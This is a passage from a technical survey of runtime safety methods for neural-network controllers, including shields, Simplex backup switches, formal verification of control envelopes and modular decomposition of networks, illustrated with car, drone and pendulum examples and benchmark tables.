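| Slippery corridor | 12.5 | 0 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 73.5 | 12.5 / 93.6 | 12.5 / 96.8 |
| Power management | 47.9 | 0 / 77.1 | 47.9 / about 100 | 6.2 / 87.0 | 9.7 / 90.8 |
| Drone, small map | 24.0 | 0 / 20.7 | 24.0 / about 100 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 20.0 / 65.6 |
| Drone, large map | 91.2 | 0 / 16.0 | 13.9 / 91.5 | 19.7 / 73.3 | 20.0 / 74.3 |

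In the corridor, the agent was already within the limit, but the classical shield blocked 98 per cent of its actions. The threshold shield exceeded the limit in two tasks. On the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the shields with a guarantee, but a builder cannot know this in advance.

Training the agent to prefer safe choices made the classical shield much less intrusive in three of the tasks. On the large drone map, for example, the share of allowed actions rose from 16.0 to 98.7 per cent. In the corridor it stayed at 2.0 per cent.

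The new shields take more time and memory to run. On the small drone map, the online shield handled about 700 queries per second and used 432 megabytes of memory, compared with 2,700 queries per second and 1.7 megabytes for the classical shield. The online shield also solves an optimisation problem for each query, so its worst-case execution time is harder to prove than that of a lookup in a table of permitted actions. The guarantee holds only if the model's probabilities are correct, and these are often harder to obtain than a list of possible events.

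### Uncertain readings and rules about numbers

A shield can only use the winning region directly if it can determine the current state. Under partial observation, it has to track every state that fits the readings so far and permit only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the grid car's sensor can be wrong by one cell and reports a gap of 7 at speed 3. The true gap could be 6, in which case keeping the speed would leave a gap of 3, which is too small, so the shield makes the car brake. With an exact sensor, the car could keep its speed. The game also becomes larger, because with n states the shield may have to track up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. *Probabilistic Logic Shields* instead combines noisy readings with the agent's policy to produce a safer policy, without dividing actions strictly into safe and unsafe.

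Rules about numbers need another extension, LTL modulo theories, which replaces propositions with statements about data, such as "the speed is above 30". An ordinary safety game would treat "above 30" and "below 20" as independent propositions and could require an output that satisfies both. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) mention earlier shields for real-valued signals that combine a safety game with an analysis of which conditions are compatible. Such a shield also has to find a number to output, not just a combination of true and false values.

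Cano and colleagues themselves study rules about speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They compute these quantities from successive positions s. For ticks of length 1, they are:

- speed: sₜ − sₜ₋₁
- acceleration: sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂
- jerk: sₜ − 3sₜ₋₁ + 3sₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₃

A jerk limit can make a safe state unsafe. Suppose the grid car's acceleration can change by at most 1 per tick, so a car that has just sped up must hold its speed for a tick before it brakes. At gap 9 and a constant speed of 2, accelerating leads to gap 6 and speed 3. Without the jerk limit, this is safe because the car needs only 3 cells to stop. With the limit, the car moves another 3, 2 and 1 cells and hits the obstacle, so the shield has to block the acceleration.

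A rule about speed has order 1, a rule about acceleration has order 2, and a rule about jerk has order 3. Cano and colleagues proved that storing the last k positions, including the current one, is always enough for a rule of order k, and that some rules of order 2 or higher need all k. Their faster method solves the lower-order rules first and discards unsafe sequences before it considers the next order.

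They compared it with two simpler methods on a laptop, using a simulated vehicle on a grid. With rules up to jerk on a grid of 41 by 41 positions, a standard construction that stores one extra position took 39.7 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes. Storing only k positions reduced this to 1.9 seconds and 220 megabytes, and solving the rules in order took 1.4 seconds. On a grid of 541 by 121 positions with rules up to order 4, only solving the rules in order finished within the 60-second limit, taking 24.3 seconds. When they raised the vehicle's top speed and loosened some of the limits, all three methods timed out. In simulated approaches to a wall, the vehicle tended to drive more slowly as they added higher-order rules.

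### Growth of the game

Even simple traffic can produce a very large game. For the grid car, gaps of 0 to 200 cells and speeds of 0 to 20 give 201 × 21 = 4,221 states. If the obstacle is a second car with its own speed, there are 88,641 states. A third car with its own gap and speed raises the number to about 374 million, not counting lanes or the memory of the safety automaton.

Builders can leave out everything that does not affect the rule. For groups of agents, Könighofer and colleagues describe using several shields, each covering only some of the agents. They also describe online shielding, which examines only the next n steps and runs between the agent's decisions. This avoids storing the whole game, but the computing time has no guaranteed upper bound. Online shielding therefore suits a robot that can wait for the result but not a car that is already moving. Systems with continuous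 positions and speeds have infinitely many states, so builders have to use a coarser model or a different method ("Switching to a proven backup controller").

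## Switching to a proven backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which places a switch beside the network, suits systems with continuous positions and speeds. The builder needs only the recoverable set of one backup controller, rather than the solution to a game with infinitely many states. Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) as a way to benefit from complex software without relying on its correctness.

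The switch has two states:

- In *network*, the switch passes on the network's command if the system will still be in the recoverable set at the next tick. Otherwise it issues the backup's command and moves to *backup*.
- In *backup*, the backup controls the system until a return condition holds, and the switch then moves to *network*.

The backup controller can be bad at the task. For a car, it may be a program that only brakes, as long as the builder can prove from which states braking avoids a collision.

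### Why the guarantee has no time limit

The proof uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every state in which the system can start.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- Every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

The system starts in the set, so it is in the set after one tick, hence after two, and after every later tick. This is the k-induction argument from the brake layer with k = 1.

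In a Simplex system, the recoverable set R is an inductive invariant of the backup controller. The switch makes R an invariant of the whole system, without any assumptions about the network. When the backup is in control, the invariance proof guarantees that the next state is in R, and when the network is in control, the next state is in R because the switch has just checked that it is.

The winning region of a safety game is the largest possible inductive invariant. R is usually smaller because it depends on what one particular backup can do, but a short formula can often describe it.

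### The switching distance for a car

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v = 20 metres per second. Its backup controller brakes at B = 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs v²/(2B) = 40 metres to stop. R therefore contains every state in which the gap g is larger than v²/(2B).

Handing over at 40 metres would be too late, because the switch acts only once per control period T. In the worst case, the network accelerates at A = 2 metres per second squared for a whole period before the backup can brake. The switching distance is therefore

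D(v) = vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B).

| Control period (s) | Distance before braking starts (m) | Speed when braking starts (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Switching distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 20.2 | 40.80 | 42.81 |
| 0.5 | 10.25 | 21.0 | 44.10 | 54.35 |

The longer period costs 11.5 metres, most of it distance the car covers before the backup can act.

To check the third condition of the invariant, one can track the margin m = g − v²/(2B), the distance left after an emergency stop. In a period of full braking, the gap and the braking distance both shrink by vT − ½BT², so m stays the same. In a period under the network's control, m may shrink, but it stays positive because g was larger than D(v). The gap only shrinks on the way to the obstacle, so a positive gap at the end of a period also rules out a collision within it. If a system can oscillate, the builder has to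 prove separately that it stays safe between ticks.

A switch that takes the network's command into account can wait longer before changing to the backup controller. If the command is to hold a constant speed, 42 metres are enough with the shorter period and 50 metres with the longer one.

The result depends heavily on B. On ice, where the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, a handover at 42.8 metres can end in a collision at 15.6 metres per second. The builder therefore has to set B to the weakest braking the car may have, so on dry roads the switch happens earlier than it needs to.

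### Returning control to the network

Returning control is safe as soon as the check for the *network* state passes again, but the check can pass almost at once. Suppose the backup takes over at a gap of 42.8 metres, with a control period of 0.1 seconds. After one period of braking, the gap is 40.83 metres and the speed is 19.5 metres per second. The switching distance at that speed is 40.77 metres, so the network gets control back. If it accelerates, the gap after the next period is 38.87 metres, and the backup has to take over again with about 6 centimetres to spare. The car is still safe, but its passengers have felt it brake, accelerate and brake within 0.3 seconds.

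The usual remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning control to the network stricter than the condition for letting the network keep it. For example, the switch might return control only when the gap exceeds D(v) by 5 metres and the backup has been in control for at least a second. Neither requirement affects the proof, since the backup is safe for as long as it runs. But a minimum time for the network would break the proof, because the switch might then be unable to hand over to the backup when it has to.

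Hysteresis can also leave the system stuck. Full braking keeps the margin at 2.8 metres, so the car stops 2.8 metres from the obstacle. The network regains control only when the margin reaches 5 metres, which cannot happen unless the obstacle moves. The builder needs another rule for this case, such as returning control at a standstill and limiting the car to walking pace.

### Deriving the backup from the network

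Braking is an obvious backup for a car, but other systems have no obvious one. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) find one by searching for a simple program that imitates the trained network and is easy enough to verify. The search starts with a linear formula whose coefficients are all zero, changes them at random, and keeps moving in the direction that brings the program's commands closer to the network's in simulation. Runs that reach an unsafe state incur a large penalty.

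For an inverted pendulum that must stay within 90 degrees of upright, with an angular speed below 90 degrees per second, the search produced the command −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular speed. This formula imitates a neural network with hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons.

The software then looks for a polynomial E(s) of the state s with three properties:

- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
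- E(s) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the software halves the region of initial states and tries again, until several programs together cover all the initial states. With a stricter limit of 23 degrees, the pendulum needed three programs. The search is not guaranteed to end, although it did in all 15 benchmarks.

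At run time, the switch predicts the next state from the network's command. If E is at most zero in that state, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, it uses the program's command instead. Zhu and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The table shows six of the 15 systems. The overhead is the extra running time compared with the network alone.

| System | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Unsafe runs without the switch | Interventions | Overhead (%) |
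|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 240, 200 | 0 | 0 | 2.03 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 240, 200 | 60 | 65 | 9.65 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 300, 200 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 300, 200 | 61 | 236 | 4.66 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 500, 400, 300 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 240, 200 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31 |

The switch prevented every violation. In seven of the 15 systems, however, the network never failed and the switch never intervened, so those runs only measure the overhead.

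The last two rows show the effect of a switch without hysteresis. In the platoon, the network often repeated an unsafe command right after a correction, and the program had to intervene several times before the cars reached a state the network could handle. In the oscillator, the switch intervened in almost 2 per cent of all steps, and 74 per cent of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision.

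How much the network adds to a safe program depends on the system. The cart with the pole took 681 steps on average to settle with the network and the switch, but 1,913 with the program alone. For the DC motor, the figures were 11.9 and 12.2, so a builder could leave the network out. The network can still help find a safe program. When the pendulum's command had to stay between −1 and 1, training a linear controller directly failed, but a search guided by the network quickly found a safe one.

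A new backup also takes less time to produce than a new network. After lengthening the pole by 15 centimetres, the researchers needed 239 seconds to compute a new program and invariant. Training the large network used in this test had taken at least 1,500 seconds.

The proof covers a simplified model of the motion based on Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. For the car, this would leave out the term ½AT², which is 25 centimetres per period at T = 0.5 seconds but only 0.1 millimetres at the 0.01-second steps in these experiments. A builder can include such errors in the proof as bounded disturbances, but has to know how large they can get.

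### A cheaper switch with a weaker guarantee

Evaluating polynomials takes time. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree of the self-driving car's polynomial from 4 to 8, the overhead rose from 7 to 27 per cent, while interventions fell by only 4 per cent. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, which avoids polynomials. Its switch compares the network's command c with the command K of a linear backup and uses K whenever |c − K| exceeds a threshold λ. For a quadcopter, the whole layer is K = −0.48η − 1.29ω and λ = 0.59.

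Aegis first approximates the system with a linear model. It then adjusts the backup until it can prove, within this model, that the backup keeps the system safe for every initial state. Finally, it chooses λ by simulating different values and looking for one that causes no violations and few unnecessary interventions.

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with the earlier method on eight systems. The averages were:

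| | Earlier method | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Added running time (s) | 2.76 | 1.28 |
| Added memory (MB) | 3.34 | 0.85 |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to compute the layer (s) | 337 | 112 |

This adds 2.2 times less time and uses 3.9 times less memory. The paper gives the networks' sizes as 0.4 to 7 million neurons, but these figures almost certainly count weights, since fully connected networks with two or three layers of that many neurons would need trillions of weights.

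Neither method allowed a violation, whereas the networks alone failed in an average of 79 of 1,000 runs. But for Aegis this is only a test result, because the proof covers the backup and not the switch. A command close to a safe one can still be unsafe if the network keeps repeating it. If the braking car's layer used this rule with λ = 0.5, a network that always commanded braking at 4.5 metres per second squared would never trigger the switch. The car would need 44.4 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so with a gap of 42.8 metres it would hit the obstacle.

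The paper's experiments show that safety depends heavily on λ. With random thresholds, 117 of 1,000 runs were unsafe, more than when no layer was used. Even 10,000 runs without a violation, the total from ten repetitions for each system, are statistically compatible with a rate of one violation in about 3,300 runs. A builder could close this gap by proving that the backup stays safe when any error of up to λ is added to its command. For the car, this means calculating R with braking of 4.5 instead of 5.

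Aegis also made the systems slower to settle. They took 13.3 steps on average with the network alone, 25.1 with the linear backup alone and 23.6 with both, so little of the network's speed advantage remained.

### Proving an envelope and checking the network against it

A third approach verifies the network before deployment, so it may not need a switch. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents one such method, VerSAILLE. It uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical systems. Models in this logic contain the differential equations of the system's motion, so the proofs cover every moment between ticks without Euler's approximation.

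The builder first proves the safety of a control envelope, which describes all the commands a controller may issue in each state. For a car that follows another car at constant speed, the envelope always allows full braking. It allows constant speed or another acceleration only if the car could still brake in time afterwards. The proof checker KeYmaera X confirms that every controller within the envelope avoids a collision for unlimited time, provided that it runs at least once every T seconds. The invariant contains the same braking distance as before, with the relative speed in place of v.

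Software then converts the envelope into an arithmetic formula that is true if the envelope allows a command in a given state. A verifier searches for a state inside the invariant in which the network's command makes this formula false. If no such state exists, the network never leaves the envelope and is itself safe for unlimited time.

Most neural network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance formulas contain v². Teuber and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions and replace each curve with straight lines that are slightly too strict. This can produce false alarms, so the tool checks each suspected violation against the exact formula. That check is feasible because a ReLU network computes a linear function within each small region.

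Teuber and colleagues tried the method on two cruise-control networks, the larger of which had four layers of 64 neurons. About 3 per cent of its inputs led to unsafe commands, and some of these caused crashes in simulation. The verifier lists all such inputs, so they could retrain the network with extra runs that started from them. After two rounds of retraining, the network was safe except at distances of less than a thousandth of the range they analysed. They suggest an emergency brake for these distances. The result is again a Simplex system, but its builder knows in advance at which distances it will switch to the brake.

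Verifiers that follow the network and the car through time did much worse than the new tool. Of four tried on 0.009 per cent of the states, only one could prove anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second of driving. The new tool took 70 seconds to cover all states, with no limit on driving time.

The hardest test used existing networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. They have six layers of 45 neurons each, the largest size the tool has verified. Teuber and colleagues analysed the case in which the other aircraft flies level, separately for each of eight previous advisories. The networks were safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and unsafe after the other six, with between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one example, the network's advisory changed from climb to descend, which led to a near collision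 six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, even the two safe cases had counterexamples.

Each complete analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The two switching methods avoid this problem because they use only the network's commands. However, the verification revealed faults that tests had missed. A network that steered a simulated airship through gusts performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not cope with unlikely combinations of wind.

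### A motorway with moving cars

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the same logic to a car in a single motorway lane, with another car ahead or behind. Both cars may change speed, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power may vary within bounds during the drive.

The calculation for the stationary obstacle extends to a moving car ahead. Suppose that car also drives at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. It then covers at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops. The switching distance for a control period of 0.1 seconds therefore falls from 42.8 to 17.8 metres, plus the length of a car if the model treats cars as points. The builder has to assume that the controlled car brakes as weakly as possible and the car ahead brakes as hard as possible.

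Prebet and colleagues use the resulting formula to check the network in advance. At run time, they use it in a switch and in a shield that picks the network's highest-ranked safe action.

The verification found many unsafe actions in two networks trained in the simulator supplied with the case study. The researchers attribute much of this to the simulator, which did not match the written specification, so the networks were trained under one set of physical rules and verified against another. Attempts to fix the differences did not remove the counterexamples. A switch would have kept such a network safe within the model, but it might have intervened so often that the backup did much of the driving.

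### Systems that cannot stop

An aircraft on the ground has a simple backup, because it can brake and stand still. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer et al., 2020) uses a taxiing aircraft to demonstrate run-time assurance, the usual name for such switches in aviation. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and several monitors checked whether the system was still safe. In simulation, the run-time assurance layer kept the aircraft safe even though the network had defects. The problem is harder in flight, because the backup has to keep the aircraft flying. In 2022, Cofer and others reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

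In principle, an inductive invariant does not require the system to stop. The pendulum never reaches a state in which its controller could switch off, but the linear program keeps it near upright for as long as it runs. The backup for such a system must be as reliable as the switch, because the backup may have to act in every tick for the rest of the operation. The backup also needs its own power, sensors and processor time.

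A model of motion alone omits fuel and battery limits. The drone that hovered whenever its safety check took too long was safe only until its battery ran out. If the model's state includes battery charge, hovering forever is no longer a valid backup, and the builder has to use one that flies home and lands.

Suppose a drone is 3 kilometres from its landing pad and flies at 10 metres per second through the air, against a headwind of up to 4 metres per second on the way back. The return takes up to 3,000/6 = 500 seconds. If the switch acts once per second, the network can use one second of battery between actions and carry the drone another 14 metres away, which adds 2.3 seconds to the return. With 30 seconds for landing, the switch has to hand over while the battery has at least 534 seconds left.

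This calculation also assumes that the pad will be free. If the pad might be occupied, the drone needs enough charge to reach a second one, and the recoverable set shrinks again.

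## Dividing a neural network into modules

The worst-case time for verifying a network grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so dividing it could make a proof much faster. If the time doubled with each neuron, a network of 60 neurons would take 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸. Three networks of 20 neurons would take 3 × 2²⁰ steps, or about three million, plus the steps needed to prove that they work together.

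To verify the parts of a neural network separately, the builder needs determinate modules. The output of a determinate module depends only on its declared inputs and state, and this remains true when other modules are connected to it, so the module can have its own contract. Suppose one module estimates the gap to the car ahead from radar readings, and another chooses the acceleration. The first module's contract might guarantee that the estimate is accurate to 0.5 metres if the readings are accurate to 0.2 metres. The second module's contract assumes this accuracy and guarantees that the car brakes in time. If the builder retrains the first module, they have to repeat only the proof of that module's contract.

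A builder can divide the task before training and train a network for each part, or train one large network and try to divide it into modules afterwards.

### Small networks for parts of a task

Researchers at the University of Auckland, where Roop and colleagues developed synchronous neural networks, have replaced single networks with groups of smaller ones. *Exploring Policy-based training and enforcement of Compositional Neural Networks* (Chatterjee, 2024) summarises the results. To sort inputs into C classes, the researchers train C − 1 small networks, each for one class, and a merge block combines their outputs. To predict a number, they divide the input features into groups and train one network per group. For example, their mood predictor has separate networks for data on diet, activity, heart, sleep, psychology and cognition.

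The table compares the divided networks with single ones. The hardware column gives the reduction in logic units on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for each design. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly assigns inputs to it.

| Task | Hardware saved (%) | Worst-case execution time saved (%) | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
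| Three small classification datasets | 40.1 to 60.8 | 88.07 | F1 lower by 0.006 to 0.028 |
| Mood on a scale of 1 to 7 | 26.7 to 85.9 | not reported | Mean error changed by at most 0.18, in either direction |
| Lane-change decisions | 22.9 to 55.0 | 85.26 | F1 between 0.038 higher and 0.175 lower |

A rough calculation explains savings of this size. Two fully connected layers of n neurons each have n² connections between them. If the network is split into three smaller ones with n/3 neurons per layer, each has n²/9 connections per pair of layers, for a total of n²/3. The three networks therefore need 67 per cent less time if they run one after another and 89 per cent less if they run in parallel.

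Quality falls only slightly on the three small datasets but sometimes falls more on the lane-change data. The harm from wrong decisions caused by a 0.175 drop in F1 could outweigh the benefit of a faster response. However, because the networks have separate weights, retraining one leaves the others unchanged.

### A collision rule split among three modules

Chatterjee also applied this approach to a car on a motorway. The system has three modules: one decides whether to change lanes, one carries out the change and one follows the car ahead. Only the decision module contains neural networks, one each for the safety of the left lane, the safety of the right lane and the opportunity in the current lane. The car-following module uses a fixed formula, and the lane-change module uses a fixed curve that moves the car 3.7 metres sideways in 5 seconds.

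The rule for the whole system is that the car must not collide with nearby cars. Chatterjee divided it into three rules and gave each module an enforcer that edits its output:

- If the gaps to the surrounding cars are too small, the enforcer changes a decision to change lanes into "stay".
- If a lane change takes longer than 6 seconds, the enforcer stops it.
- If the gap to the car ahead is less than 2 metres, the enforcer makes the car brake at u²/(2 × gap) or harder, where u is the speed.

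Each enforcer can ensure that its own rule holds, but the three rules together do not imply the original one. At 20 metres per second and 2 metres behind a stationary car, the third rule requires braking at 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres per second squared. A car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 2 metres only if it is travelling at about 4.5 metres per second or less. The car-following formula should normally make the car brake much earlier, so the enforcer matters when something has already gone wrong, and it may then be too late to stop. The second rule could even cause a collision, since a car that stops its lane change after 6 seconds may be straddling two lanes. Proving the system safe would require a model of the traffic and a proof that the three rules are sufficient for safety in that model.

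The rule about gaps is weaker still, because software mined it from recordings of traffic on two American motorways. It consists of linear inequalities, one of which requires the distance to the car behind in the left lane to exceed 16.07 + 6.62 × velocity + 10.74 × acceleration. An optimiser adjusted the coefficients until 90 per cent of the data points satisfied the rule. The rule therefore describes what most drivers did, which may differ from what prevents collisions. In the matching inequality for the right lane, the velocity coefficient is −3.11, so a higher velocity increases the required distance in the left lane but reduces it in the right, a difference that braking distances do not explain.

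Chatterjee also trained networks on the mined rule, hoping they would need fewer corrections. He reports that the networks' decisions followed the rule in 71 per cent of cases in one test and 83 per cent in another, but he labels both results as coming from networks not trained on it. One label is probably a mistake, and the higher figure presumably belongs to the trained networks, since he concludes that training on the rule helps. If the percentages refer to all test cases, the enforcer would still have to correct about one decision in six.

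### Contracts that fit together

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, proved that their modules' contracts are sufficient for the whole task. They simulated a small racing car that steers by laser distance readings and has to stay clear of the walls. Their tracks consist of five types of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

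Each type of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in an exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

The entry regions are an inductive invariant that the builder checks once per segment instead of once per tick. The proof therefore covers tracks of any length, with segments in any order.

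The regions have to be small for the proof to succeed. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the entry region the software computed was only 8 centimetres wide and allowed the heading to deviate by at most about a quarter of a degree. The proof used slightly larger regions to allow for approximation errors in the verifier.

Dividing the task also made training easier. None of the single networks trained for a whole track completed a lap safely, even with two layers of 256 neurons. The divided controller succeeded with 64 neurons per layer. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger single network or a different reward might also have worked.

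Verification was still slow. The researchers split the entry region of each turn into 1,000 pieces, and verifying each piece took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the turn. The four turns therefore needed about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each core handled one piece at a time. Only about 5 per cent of this time was spent verifying the networks. Much of the difficulty came from the laser readings, because the verifier has to handle each wall that a ray might hit as a separate case.

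The contracts apply to segments, not to individual networks. The car has no map, so another network, the mode predictor, infers the type of segment from the laser readings and selects the steering network. Because the predictor is sometimes wrong when the car is still far from a turn, the proof for each segment has to include the predictor and every steering network it might select. If the builder retrains the network for sharp turns, the proofs for other segments may no longer hold, even though the steering networks for those segments haven't changed.

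### Replacing a controller within a fixed error

A builder who already has a proven controller can use it as the contract for a network. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) proposes this for robot software designed in RoboChart, a graphical modelling language with a formal semantics. The network has to accept the same inputs in the same order as the original controller and produce the same outputs, though each output value may differ by up to a fixed error ε.

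His example is a two-wheeled Segway robot balanced by a simple controller. The controller computes P × e + D × d, where e is the angle error, d is its change, and P and D are constants. To verify a neural network that replaces this controller, software divides the ranges of e and d into intervals. For each pair of intervals, a network verifier called Marabou searches for inputs at which the network's output is too high or too low. The builder can use any it finds to retrain the network.

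The search compares the network's output with the formula's value at the edges of the intervals, so the error bound it proves is slightly larger than ε. If P = 2, D = 1 and the intervals are 0.01 wide, the formula can change by 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 within a pair of intervals. The builder has to add this amount to ε or use narrower intervals.

There is little reason to replace such a short formula with a network. The method is more useful for controllers that take up a lot of memory. Attala mentions an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which a network needed a thousandth of the storage of the original look-up table.

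The method applies only to controllers without memory that read all their inputs before they produce outputs, and to fully connected ReLU networks. Properties proven for the original system carry over with a tolerance of ε on the values the controller sets. If one network is within ε of the controller and a second is within ε of the first, the second may differ from the controller by 2ε, so the builder has to compare every new version with the original controller. Attala also notes that the relation between network and controller is not compositional in general, so replacing several controllers needs a further argument about their combined error.

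### Cutting up a trained network

Many networks already exist as a single piece, and dividing the task again would mean training from scratch. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, instead extract one module per class from a trained image classifier, extending their 2020 method for simpler networks. To extract a module for cats, for example, the software takes three steps:

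1. It feeds the network cat images from the training data and removes every neuron whose output is zero or less for all of them.
2. It feeds in about as many images of other classes and restores some of the removed neurons. Without this step, the module would tend to call everything a cat.
3. It merges the outputs for all other classes into a single output, "not a cat", and removes neurons that serve only this output.

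To classify an image, the software runs all the modules and lets them vote.

*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a memory between steps. Neuron activity in these networks is rarely exactly zero, so the software compares each neuron's average activity for the chosen class with its activity for other classes, and removes neurons that are more active for the others.

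A module also has to account for time. Models with an output at each step lost an average of 50.87 percentage points of accuracy when the same reduced network was used at every step, but only 1.02 points when the neurons were chosen separately for each step. Apparently, the same neuron can matter for a class at one step and not at another. However, choosing neurons this way means the module stores a separate copy of its recurrent weights for every step, so it grows with the length of the sequence.

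The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The results for recurrent networks exclude translation, which has its own measure of quality.

| Use of the modules | Convolutional networks | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| All modules together, compared with the original network | −1.77 | −0.6 |
| Two modules from the same dataset, compared with a newly trained network | +2.5 | −0.58 |
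| Two modules from different datasets, compared with a newly trained network | −7.63 | −3.25 to −6.22 |
| One module replaced by a better one for the same class | +0.7 | −2.66 to +0.07 |
| One module replaced by one from a different dataset | +2.5 | −8.47 |

The original convolutional networks were weak, classifying 85 to 87 per cent of images correctly on the easiest dataset but only 32 to 33 per cent on the hardest. It is unclear whether the losses would stay small for more accurate networks.

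Modules worked well for translation, with one module per target language. Imtiaz and colleagues added a Ukrainian module to a model that translated English into French, German and Italian. The average BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, was 31.9 or 32.5, depending on where the module came from. A model trained on all four languages scored 32.1. Translation may suit modules because the user chooses the language, so no vote among the modules is needed.

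### Shared neurons

Modules that use the same neurons are hard to separate. Suppose a layer has four neurons. Cat images activate the first three, and dog images activate the last three. The second and third neurons then belong to both modules. The builder can copy them into each module, but each copy still contains weights that training adjusted for cats and dogs together.

Both studies measured the overlap between each module and the original network with the Jaccard index, the number of shared elements divided by the number of elements in either. The average was 0.63 for the convolutional networks and 0.82 to 0.83 for the recurrent ones. If a module is part of the network, the index equals the share of the network it contains. Two modules that each contain 63 per cent of the network must share at least 26 per cent of it, and two that each contain 83 per cent must share at least 66 per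 cent. These figures suggest that the modules are not "significantly different" from the original networks, as Imtiaz and colleagues describe them. Their software also stopped removing neurons at 20 per cent, because removing more harmed the modules.

Large modules also fail to make proofs easier. In one of Pan and Rajan's networks for ten classes, the index was 0.75, so the ten modules together are about 7.5 times the size of the original. A verifier must check each module and the vote.

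In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) deliberately increase the sharing. Their method leaves the trained weights W unchanged and learns a mask M of zeros and ones for each class. A layer computes (W ⊙ M)ᵀx for the input x, where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, so each zero in M switches off a connection. During training, each connection has a score, and the mask keeps the k per cent with the highest scores.

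Kingetsu and colleagues found that masks trained in the ordinary way keep different connections for different classes, which makes the combined network large. They therefore penalise scores that differ from the average over all classes, which encourages the masks to share connections. If two masks each keep 10 per cent of the connections, the combined network needs 20 per cent when they have none in common and 10 per cent when they are identical. They want the smaller network because they aim to build compact classifiers quickly. Sharing is a drawback for a builder who wants to replace only one module, because changing a shared weight changes every module that uses it.

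Training can also encourage separation from the start. *Improving DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) presents a method called MODA, which adds terms to the training objective so that inputs of the same class activate similar neurons, inputs of different classes activate different ones, and few neurons are active at a time. This makes it easier to cut the network apart, but the resulting modules still have no contracts. (Researchers who look for circuits inside networks also have to deal with shared neurons, as "Extracting a state machine or program from a trained network" explains.)

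### Accuracy is not a contract

All these methods define a module by the class it recognises and judge it by its average accuracy. A contract would have to state which inputs the module handles correctly. An accuracy of 95 per cent does not identify which inputs the module gets wrong, so the next module cannot rely on any particular output.

Pan and Rajan's motivating example illustrates the problem. Google's photo app had labelled a Black woman as a gorilla, and they proposed replacing the faulty module instead of retraining the whole network. They recreated the situation with a network for 202 classes and tried four repairs. Overall accuracy went from 26.6 per cent to between 24.0 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the repair. But they did not report how often the repaired networks still labelled people as gorillas, which is the only figure that would show whether the repairs had worked.

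The vote also makes the modules depend on each other. A new module with overly high confidence can win votes on images from other classes, even if the modules for those classes are unchanged. Combining modules from different datasets initially lowered accuracy by 12.06 points, because no module had learned to reject the other module's class. Pan and Rajan reduced the drop to 7.63 points by adjusting each module with examples of the class it would be combined with. A module that needs this adjustment for each new combination is not determinate in the sense a builder needs.

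### How errors grow between modules

Even modules with proven error bounds can produce a large error when connected in series. Suppose each module's output is within ε of the intended output for every input it may receive, and each intended function has sensitivity L, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most L times as much. The second module receives an input that is wrong by up to ε. This shifts its intended output by up to Lε, and the module's own error adds up to another ε.

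With an error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 5, the bounds for three modules are:

- after the first module, 0.01
- after the second, 5 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06
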